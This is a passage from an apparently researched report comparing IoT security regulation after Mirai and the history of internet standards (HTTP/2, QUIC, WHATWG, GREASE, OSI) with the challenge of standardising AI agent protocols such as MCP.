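Mirai's operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic until they stopped responding. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. An earlier attack hit security journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits a second, 35 times the average attack on the site. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, which ran domain name services for other companies, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker was probably targeting gaming networks, including PlayStation's,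 which used Dyn.

The owners of infected devices were often far from the damage. On the day of the largest attack on Krebs, 41.5 percent of the devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, whereas about half of Mirai's targets were in the United States.

Companies that controlled many devices could act quickly. The router variant knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, but the company soon repaired them through its automatic update system. At Telefónica Colombia, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent in five months, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that the company intervened. Nobody could do this for cameras whose makers had no update system.

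### From advice to law

In March 2018, 19 months after Mirai appeared, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines. Each described an outcome and left manufacturers to decide how to achieve it. Eleven months later, ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code. It published a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, 27 months after the code. The median for an RFC that year was 38 months.

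California made its rules binding before ETSI had finished. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices. If people can log in to a device from outside their local network, either a unique password or making the user create a new login before first use counts as reasonable. A maker could argue that some other feature is also reasonable, so the law does not quite ban shared passwords. Customers cannot sue under the law, so only public lawyers such as the attorney general can enforce it.

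The main binding rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Start | Months after Mirai | Passwords | Updates | Vulnerability reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2020 | 41 | Unique, or a new login before first use, counts as reasonable security | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| UK | April 2024 | 93 | Unique, or chosen by the user | Publish how long updates will last | Publish a contact and response times |
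| EU radio-equipment rules | August 2025 | 108 | General duty to protect networks, personal data and payments | Left to supporting standards | No specific duty |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | 121 and 136 | Secure default settings | Security updates, usually for at least five years | Tell authorities about exploited flaws within 24 hours |

The first binding rule therefore took effect after 41 months, and the first outright ban after 93. DSIT calls the UK's law the world's first on the security of consumer connectable products, but California's law had already been in force for more than four years.

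The EU's radio-equipment rules took effect a year later than planned because the supporting standards were late, as with the AI Act. When the European Commission accepted those standards in 2025, it withheld the usual presumption of compliance from devices that let users go without a password.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as hardware, but only its reporting duties apply so far. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

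### What the UK ban allows

The UK regulated three subjects from the code: passwords, vulnerability reports and information about updates. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) are specific enough to test. Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. Unique passwords must not follow a pattern, such as "password1" and "password2", or come from public information. A maker that meets the relevant password provisions of EN 303 645 also satisfies the UK rule.

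However, the ban applies only once a device has left its factory state. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* explains that a maker may still give devices a shared password for opening the setup screen, where the owner chooses a new one. The regulations set no minimum strength for the new password, so an owner can pick one from Mirai's list. Bursztein recommends limiting the rate of login attempts to make guessing harder, but the UK does not require such a limit.

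The duty on updates is weaker still. A maker has to publish the date when updates will end and cannot make it earlier afterwards, but the original date can be as early as the maker likes. This helps only buyers who check the date, who can then avoid a camera with one month of support.

### Have makers complied?

The best direct evidence on passwords comes from just before the UK rules began. In DSIT's survey, 17 of 33 makers had already introduced compliant passwords for all their products. A separate check of public information found that 32 of 70 companies complied at least partly. The survey probably overstates compliance across the market, because the researchers had identified 394 makers and some declined to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply. Participants found the rules mostly easy to implement, and their main difficulty was promising how long they would provide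 updates.

Later evidence covers vulnerability reports. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, looked for a public way to report security flaws to each of 491 makers worldwide:

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The largest annual rise in the series came in 2024, when the UK rules took effect. The law probably contributed, and some makers mention it in their policies, but the sample also changes each year. It includes companies that may not sell in the UK, so the 59.5 percent without a contact may not all be breaking UK law. Only 27.7 percent had both a policy and a timetable for responding, which the UK requires. Among makers new to the sample, 16 of 68 had a policy.

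UK law also applies to retailers, so they may matter as much as makers. Panesar and colleagues checked up to 15 popular makers at each of 15 retailers, and at three UK retailers every maker they checked had a policy for reporting security flaws. Customers there were much less likely to come across a maker without one than the worldwide figures suggest. These findings don't show whether the devices have safe passwords, since a company can publish an email address for reporting flaws and still sell a badly protected camera.

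The UK can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the rules, promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach in its guidance, *Regulations*. OPSS's published enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 are listed under construction products and product safety, with no heading for device security. The list covers only six months, and informal warnings might not appear on it. OPSS also has a lot of other work. *Delivery Report 2025/26* estimates that its rules cover almost 307,000 businesses outside construction, including makers of fireworks, vapes and tumble dryers.

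### Old devices and newer botnets

The UK law applies to any new product that a business makes available after the start date, including stock already in warehouses. Makers told DSIT they might have to scrap some of that stock. But a camera bought in 2016 could stay connected with its original password, and nobody had to find or replace the camera.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes a little further. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, makers must report exploited flaws they learn of, even in products they no longer support. They do not have to search their old products for flaws. Their duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period, so authorities may receive a report about a flaw that the maker has no duty to fix.

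Botnets have meanwhile become much larger. In 2025, Cloudflare measured an attack of 29.7 terabits a second, about 48 times the volume of Mirai's attack on Krebs. It came from Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and other devices. In January 2026, Krebs reported that another botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap Android TV boxes. Many of the boxes shipped with a debugging tool switched on, which let anyone on the same network take control of them without a password.

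These attacks do not show that the UK or Californian rules failed, because the devices are spread around the world and many may predate the rules. A fair test would compare infection rates for new devices in countries with and without a ban. But Kimwolf does show a weakness in banning one specific bad default, since a rule requiring unique passwords does little about a device that requires no password. Antonakakis and colleagues had already called random passwords only a first step, and recommended that devices also block outside connections unless the owner allows them.

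### How far the comparison with agents goes

Some of the same incentives apply to agents. Customers whose records leak from an open MCP server usually had no say in how the company set it up. Regulators could test for open servers as easily as for a shared password, by calling a server's tools without credentials.

Agents should be easier to fix, because companies can update hosted assistants and remote MCP servers centrally, as Deutsche Telekom did with its routers. The operator of an open server also has more reason to act than the owner of an infected camera, because the leaked data may belong to its own customers. A server running on the traveller's own computer is more like the camera, particularly if its developer has abandoned it.

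The legal comparison is weaker because device rules rely on makers, importers and shops that a regulator can identify and fine, while the author of a free MCP server may be one volunteer in another country. The UK's rules also exempt most laptops and desktop computers and do not count API keys, which many MCP servers use, as passwords. The Cyber Resilience Act could require safer defaults in some commercial agent software from December 2027.

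By then, MCP's developers will probably have published several more versions. A law requiring a particular login method, or a rule written around MCP's old sessions, could be out of date before it took effect. A rule requiring remote servers to refuse unidentified callers unless the operator chooses otherwise would have made sense for all five versions so far.

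## Which methods help standards keep pace, and what does each cost?

A rule that remote servers must refuse unidentified callers can remain valid through many versions of MCP because it doesn't specify a technique for doing so. Standards bodies have several other ways to cope with technology that changes faster than they publish. The best-documented is to start from a protocol that a company has already shipped.

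### Starting from a protocol that already runs

Google announced SPDY, a faster way to carry web pages, on 12 November 2009 in *A 2x Faster Web* (Belshe and Peon, 2009). Browsers at the time had to open several connections to fetch several files at once. SPDY sent all the requests over one connection and compressed their headers, the lines that describe each request. By 2012, Chrome, Firefox and Opera supported it, as did large sites such as Twitter and Facebook.

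Google's second attempt at a faster web was QUIC, which replaces TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data in order. Google took both attempts to the IETF. The social network Bluesky developed the AT Protocol, which lets people move an account to another hosting company without breaking the links to their posts. That protocol went to the IETF in 2025.

| | SPDY, later HTTP/2 | QUIC | AT Protocol |
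|---|---|---|---|
| Public | November 2009 | 2013 | 2022 |
| Brought to the IETF | February 2012 | 2015 | 2025 |
| Working group starts | First group draft, November 2012 | 2016 | April 2026 |
| Standard | May 2015 | May 2021 | None yet |

HTTP/2 took 39 months from Google's first Internet-Draft to publication, by the dates in *RFC 7540 is HTTP/2* (2015). That is almost exactly the average in Huitema's sample, and QUIC took longer, about six years. Starting from a working protocol therefore did not make publication faster, but people could use Google's versions in the meantime.

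It also gave reviewers something to test. *HTTP/2 Approved* (Nottingham and Leiba, 2015) reports over 200 design issues, 17 drafts and 30 implementations. The working group marked some drafts as ready to implement, and browser and server makers brought their code to meetings to test whether their programs worked together. The group changed SPDY's message format, its compression and the way it carried ordinary web requests.

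The new compression removed a security flaw. *HPACK* (Peon and Ruellan, 2015) explains that SPDY used DEFLATE, a general compression method that replaces repeated text with a short reference. In September 2012, researchers disclosed CRIME, an attack that exploited this. The attacker makes a traveller's browser send requests containing guesses at the cookie that keeps the traveller logged in. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so the attacker can tell when a guess matches the start of the cookie because the message is slightly shorter. The attacker can then work out the rest one character at a time.

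HTTP/2 replaced DEFLATE, the algorithm gzip uses, with HPACK, which makes an attacker guess a whole value at once but compresses less well. Nottingham, who chaired the working group, told critics that the aim was safety and that the group would have used gzip if it could have ignored the CRIME attack. The IETF did not discover the flaw, but it was able to keep it out of HTTP/2 because it had not yet published the standard.

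Google then retired SPDY. Béky (2016), in *Transitioning from SPDY to HTTP/2*, reported that nine months after the HTTP/2 standard came out, Chrome received over 25 percent of web resources through HTTP/2 and less than 5 percent through SPDY. Chrome dropped SPDY a few months later. A server that had not upgraded could still use the older HTTP/1.1, so its visitors lost only some speed.

QUIC changed more. Google's version carried only web traffic and used Google's own encryption. The IETF group separated the general transport from the web part, now called HTTP/3, and replaced Google's encryption with TLS 1.3. Bishop (2021) writes in *HTTP/3 and QUIC* that the switch to TLS also helped companies that had been unsure whether Google's encryption met their regulatory requirements.

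The QUIC working group had planned to finish in November 2018, according to *HTTP/3 explained*, but it took 30 months longer. One dispute was over how two programs should agree on a version of QUIC without an attacker interfering. The group left most of that mechanism out of version 1 so that it could publish. Clients and servers that supported only version 1 could work without it, but the group still had to write it later.

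Meanwhile, companies had to run or choose between two versions of QUIC. The IETF's version began to diverge from Google's in 2017, according to Chromium's *QUIC, a multiplexed transport over UDP*. Akamai deployed Google's version in 2016 and by 2018 had nearly as many QUIC endpoints as Google. *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications* (2025) describes significant differences between the two versions, so switching required a real migration. Chrome turned on the standard version for all users in 2021, and Google retired its own.

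An MCP standard could follow the same route, but Google had two advantages that MCP's maintainers lack. It controlled a popular browser and many of the services that browser visited, so it could change both ends of the connection. Its protocols also had a safe fallback, whereas an assistant that stops supporting an old version of MCP may lose the connection altogether.

The AT Protocol is a closer match because many independent projects already use it. Its supporters held a BoF in November 2025, and AT Protocol's *Kicking off the ATP Working Group at the IETF* (2026) announced a working group five months later, on 2 April. The agentproto proponents had less existing work to present when they started, and participants at their BoF voted against the proposed scope.

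The charter in the IETF's *Authenticated Transfer (atp)* requires the group to weigh any change against its effect on existing implementations and to stay compatible with both account identifier systems now in use. This reassures developers, but it makes early mistakes harder to fix. For example, the protocol's addresses can contain an account identifier with colons in a place where the IETF's general rules for web addresses use a colon to introduce a port number. These addresses break the rules, but changing them would break existing links. The group discussed the problem in July, and it was still on the IETF's agenda for 18 November. The main draft still carried its author's name, which usually means no working group has adopted it.

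### Standardising only what changes slowly

The AT Protocol group standardises how accounts store public data, how servers copy it and how programs refer to it. It leaves out private data, the meaning of social actions such as following someone, and application-specific formats, so Bluesky can add a new kind of post without asking the IETF.

QUIC has an even smaller fixed core. One of its documents, RFC 8999, covers only the few properties that the network can see and no version may change. Everything else can differ in version 2. Thomson and Pauly recommend stating these fixed properties clearly, with examples of what is *not* fixed, because developers otherwise rely on details that the designers meant to change.

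For agents, the slow-changing part is mostly identity and authorisation, which MCP and A2A both need. In the July discussion recorded by the IETF, Artur Hecker said the protocol for passing context between agents should leave out the details of each use, or "the work will never finish". The protocol might carry only a short description and a pointer to data that it does not interpret. Justin Richer saw agentproto's framework as a set of slots for the identity and authorisation groups to fill.

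This method can also shorten response time. MCP tied tokens to individual servers within 84 days because the IETF had already published the technique. But a finished standard does not protect users if a protocol makes it optional or omits part of it, as MCP did with the defence against mix-up attacks. The method also does little for interoperability, because two agents could prove their identities and still fail to understand each other's messages.

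A group can also misjudge what will stay the same. For example, sessions probably looked like a basic part of MCP in 2024. A reasonable test is whether older systems with different designs have needed the same thing. Web shops, email and online banking all have to identify the other side, but many work without protocol-level sessions.

### Publishing faster

The Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) has gone furthest in shortening publication time. People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded it in 2004. It maintains HTML, the language of web pages, as a *living standard*, a single document that the editors update whenever they accept a change. A new feature normally needs support from the makers of at least two browser engines, no strong objection from another, and tests.

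W3C published its own numbered editions of HTML for years, including HTML5, which took 81 months. In 2019, it agreed to treat WHATWG's text as the only current version. A correction can now enter the standard within days or weeks of someone proposing it.

WHATWG works quickly partly because it has fewer people to satisfy. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla hold the seats on its steering group. Anyone can propose a change, but a website owner who dislikes a feature cannot block it if the browser makers agree on it.

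A living standard also suits browsers better than agent servers. Most browsers update themselves, so few people use one from two years ago. An MCP server may run for years without an update, and its developer needs to know which rules it was built to follow. MCP's dated versions make that clear, but proposals have to wait for the next release. The maintainers could still publish dated security corrections between releases.

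ISO has a different shortcut for specifications that are already finished. Under its *fast-track* procedure, an eligible organisation can submit one directly to the enquiry vote. The joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology also lets approved consortia submit what it calls *publicly available specifications*. Both routes skip most of the drafting because the text already exists.

Microsoft's Office Open XML, the format behind `.docx` files, shows how this can go wrong. The standards group Ecma adopted it in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and the IEC. National bodies had five months to examine about 6,000 pages. They rejected it in September 2007 and submitted more than 3,500 comments. At a meeting the next February, delegates had five days to consider about 1,000 proposed responses, so they settled most of them in one written ballot without discussing each one. The format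 won approval that spring, four countries appealed unsuccessfully, and ISO published it in November 2008.

That took 23 months from Ecma's approval, which is shorter than the standard 36-month track but only one month shorter than the 24-month track. The shortcut reduced review time more than it reduced total time.

MCP and A2A could use the second route, because a Linux Foundation affiliate is an approved submitter. The foundation's SPDX format, which lists the components in a piece of software, became an ISO standard this way in 2021. By April 2024, the SPDX project had released a redesigned version 3.0, while the ISO standard still described version 2.2.1. MCP plans a release every six months, so an ISO edition of it would go out of date sooner than SPDX's did. That edition could help governments that prefer to buy products based on ISO standards, but developers could not rely on it to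 build a current server.

### Making replacement routine

A late standard can still work if people can easily replace the old version. TLS let browsers announce new versions, but Cloudflare's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* describes how some servers mishandled those announcements. Browsers responded by falling back to older versions, and the POODLE attack exploited that fallback.

The mistake stayed hidden because browsers did not announce any version that those servers had never seen. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, shows how greasing works in TLS:

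1. The IETF reserves values that will never have a meaning. For many fields there are 16 of them, in a pattern from `0x0A0A` to `0xFAFA`.
2. A browser picks one at random and adds it to the list of options it offers.
3. A correct server ignores it and chooses a real option.
4. A faulty server breaks the connection, so its developer learns about the bug straight away.
5. If a server *chooses* the meaningless value, the browser must refuse to continue.

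A browser that changed its GREASE values on every attempt might fail once, retry and succeed, and nobody would notice the bug. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping the values constant for a period, such as one software release. Browsers also shouldn't retry with GREASE turned off, since that would hide the same bugs.

GREASE could not have tested the old TLS version rule, because a browser announced only the highest version it supported, and a false number would have changed what it was offering. TLS 1.3 uses a list of versions instead, so a browser can safely add a meaningless one. This redesign avoided the existing bugs and made new ones easier to find.

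The bugs had already caused trouble in 2017, when browser makers tested TLS 1.3. Connection failures rose by about 1.5 percentage points in Firefox and 3.4 in Chrome, apparently because of equipment on the network. Even a 96 percent success rate is far too low for something people use all day.

GREASE also misses problems that do not involve unknown values. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers uses larger keys, which can split a browser's first message across two network packets. *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that 0.02 percent of the servers behind Cloudflare's network consistently failed when this happened. Some treated the first part as the whole message. Incompatible products were one reason Chrome did not turn on this encryption by default on desktop computers until March 2024.

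*Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pauly, 2025) proposes adding meaningless values to a protocol and varying how programs use it. An MCP client could occasionally announce an extension that does not exist, and a test server could list its tools in a different order each time. This would be easy to do now, but client makers will be reluctant to try it once thousands of companies depend on servers that it would break.

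Expiry dates put more pressure on operators. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates cut a certificate's maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Operators who renew every few weeks can move to a safer kind of certificate quickly, but if they forget to renew, visitors to their sites see a warning. MCP's deprecation policy sets a minimum life for features but no maximum, so an old feature can stay in use indefinitely. An end date would prevent that, but it would also cut off harmless servers that nobody maintains.

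### Laws, tests and platforms

The methods described so far mostly affect what a specification contains. Governments can help get it adopted by requiring an outcome. The UK's device law does this for passwords, and accepts ETSI's standard as one way to comply. If attackers find a weakness in one technique, the standards body can replace that technique without waiting for new legislation.

Outcome rules work best when an inspector can test them. An inspector can easily check whether a system refuses callers without credentials, but it can take a court case to settle whether its security is "reasonable". A law that relies on unfinished standards may have to wait for them, as Europe's AI Act did. Government buyers can move faster than legislators because an agency can put the requirement in its next contract, but they influence only companies that want to sell to them.

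Large platforms can require a change without any law, as Google did with its rules for bulk email senders. Early figures for TLS 1.3 show how much adoption depends on controlling both ends of a connection. Facebook, which ran its own apps and servers, used TLS 1.3 for over half of its internet traffic by August 2018, the month the standard came out. Cloudflare had offered it to customers since September 2016 but did not control the browsers of people visiting those customers' sites. TLS 1.3 accounted for 0.06 percent of Cloudflare's connections in December 2017 and 5 to 6 percent the following May.

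The largest assistants could make similar demands of the services they connect to. They could warn operators for six months, label servers that do not check callers, and then refuse to connect to those servers. This would probably shorten deployment lag more than any change to the specification. But it would let a few companies decide who can reach their users, and a small hotel that was cut off would have nobody to appeal to. The companies could reduce that risk by publishing the test and its deadline in advance and applying the test to their own servers.

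Conformance tests help earlier in the process. QUIC's developers met at hackathons to connect their programs, which exposed unclear passages in the drafts, according to Bishop. Nick Banks of Microsoft, quoted in IETF's *Innovative New Technology for Sending Data Over the Internet* (2021), had "no doubt" that the process would have taken longer without the hackathons. Banks was a participant, and QUIC was still late, but finding bugs in early drafts plausibly saved time. In return, engineers had to spend time on more than a dozen implementations of a specification that was still changing.

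Tests can miss unsafe defaults because a library can pass every test with authentication turned on and still ship with it turned off. MCP's test suite should therefore run a server with the official library's default settings and check whether it accepts unauthenticated clients.

### Using AI to draft and review

Standards groups have begun to use AI for some of their paperwork. Orie Steele, who co-chaired the IETF's agentproto BoF, compiled its draft minutes with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8. Two people had taken notes as usual, and the agent combined their notes with the chat transcript and slides. The draft includes a request for participants to correct it and to check speakers' names and affiliations against the recording.

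The minutes contain no figures for time saved or errors corrected, and there is little other evidence on how AI affects the quality of standards work. Somebody has to check the draft, though, because Richard Barnes's request for an example of a session layer in a less changeable setting appears under two agenda items in almost the same words. Barnes may have asked twice, or the agent may have recorded one comment twice.

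Even very good drafting tools would save only a modest amount of time. In Huitema's sample, the stages from the IETF-wide last call to publication took 214 of 1,213 days. If AI halved that time, the total would fall by 107 days, or 9 percent. Most of the remaining time passes while a working group argues, waits for implementations or does other things. AI could help there by writing test implementations quickly, but companies would still have to decide which of them should give up its preferred design.

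Faster drafting may also lengthen the queue for review. The IETF already receives far more drafts than it publishes as RFCs. If the number of drafts doubled while the number of experienced reviewers stayed the same, each draft would get half as much of their attention on average.

Security review looks more promising. A model asked to compare MCP's March 2025 rules with the IETF's documents on OAuth could plausibly have spotted the missing defence against mix-up attacks the same day. The maintainers would still have had to judge whether it mattered. If a model raised 50 objections to a draft and each took half an hour to assess, checking them all would take 25 hours. That would be worthwhile if ten were real flaws, but not if none were.

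### OSI and the case for waiting

All these methods assume that a standard should come sooner. The history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) is the best reason to doubt that.

ISO started OSI in 1977 so that computers from different makers could communicate. Governments, telephone companies and most large computer makers supported it, and in 1984 ISO published a model that divided networking into seven layers. Committees then had to specify protocols for the layers. Their members wanted different things, so they often included several designs, such as five classes of transport protocol and two incompatible approaches to the network beneath them. As a result, two products could both follow OSI standards and still be unable to connect.

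TCP/IP, the internet's set of protocols, was already working. The US research network ARPANET switched to it on 1 January 1983, and the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of the Unix operating system. Universities could install it, find problems and share fixes. They could also read the specifications for free, while ISO charged for its standards.

The US government tried to settle the matter through purchasing. From August 1990, federal agencies had to include OSI in their requirements for new networks. But OSI products were expensive and often incomplete, so many agencies kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. It had required a specific technology before the products were ready. If it had required only that computers from different makers work together, agencies could have chosen TCP/IP.

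OSI's failure supports the argument that early variety is useful. At the agentproto BoF, Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation could be "early-phase experimentation". Rachmany also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Eliot Lear warned that frameworks are risky and recalled one that arguably nobody had ever deployed. MCP's removal of sessions gives their caution some support, since an early standard might have fixed sessions in place.

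But TCP/IP also kept weaknesses from its early years. A computer can put a false source address on the data it sends, and attackers still use this to hide where a flood of traffic comes from. Once millions of machines relied on the protocol, checking those addresses required work by network operators whose own customers gained little from it. Experiments with agents can leave the same kind of problem. A company can learn a lot from trying an open server, but the server may leak the booking records of people who never agreed to take part.

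The two views conflict less if each decision is considered separately. The case for waiting is weaker when a choice is easy to reverse and its absence does more harm. It makes sense to wait before choosing a message format, because choosing too early can force thousands of developers to rewrite their software, while having two competing formats is mostly an inconvenience. There is less reason to delay requiring callers to identify themselves by default. Operators can turn the requirement off if it doesn't suit their servers, but nobody can recall data that leaks without it.

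OSI offers some evidence for dividing the work this way. Its directory standards included X.509, a format for digital certificates published in 1988. Netscape used X.509 certificates in SSL, and browsers still use them to check websites' identities, although most of OSI has fallen out of use.

### Which delay does each method shorten?

| Method | Publication time | Response time | Deployment lag | Main cost |
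|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a running protocol | No clear saving | Little effect | Shorter, because software already exists | Two versions to support during the change |
| Standardise slow-changing parts | Probably shorter | Shorter when a finished technique fits | Little effect | Products can still ignore or misuse the standard |
| Living standard | Much shorter | Much shorter | Little effect by itself | Less outside control and no fixed text |
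| ISO fast-track or submission by a consortium | Shorter within ISO, not from the original draft | Little effect | Little effect | Rushed review and outdated editions |
| GREASE and expiry dates | Little effect | Little effect | Shorter | Broken connections |
| Law or procurement | None, and law may have to wait for standards | Little effect | Shorter for new products | Enforcement, and old products stay in use |
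| Conformance tests | Possibly shorter | Possibly shorter | Shorter | Engineers' time |
| Platform requirements | None | None | Much shorter | More power for large companies |
| AI drafting and review | Slightly shorter, unless drafts multiply | Possibly shorter | Little effect | Checking the output |
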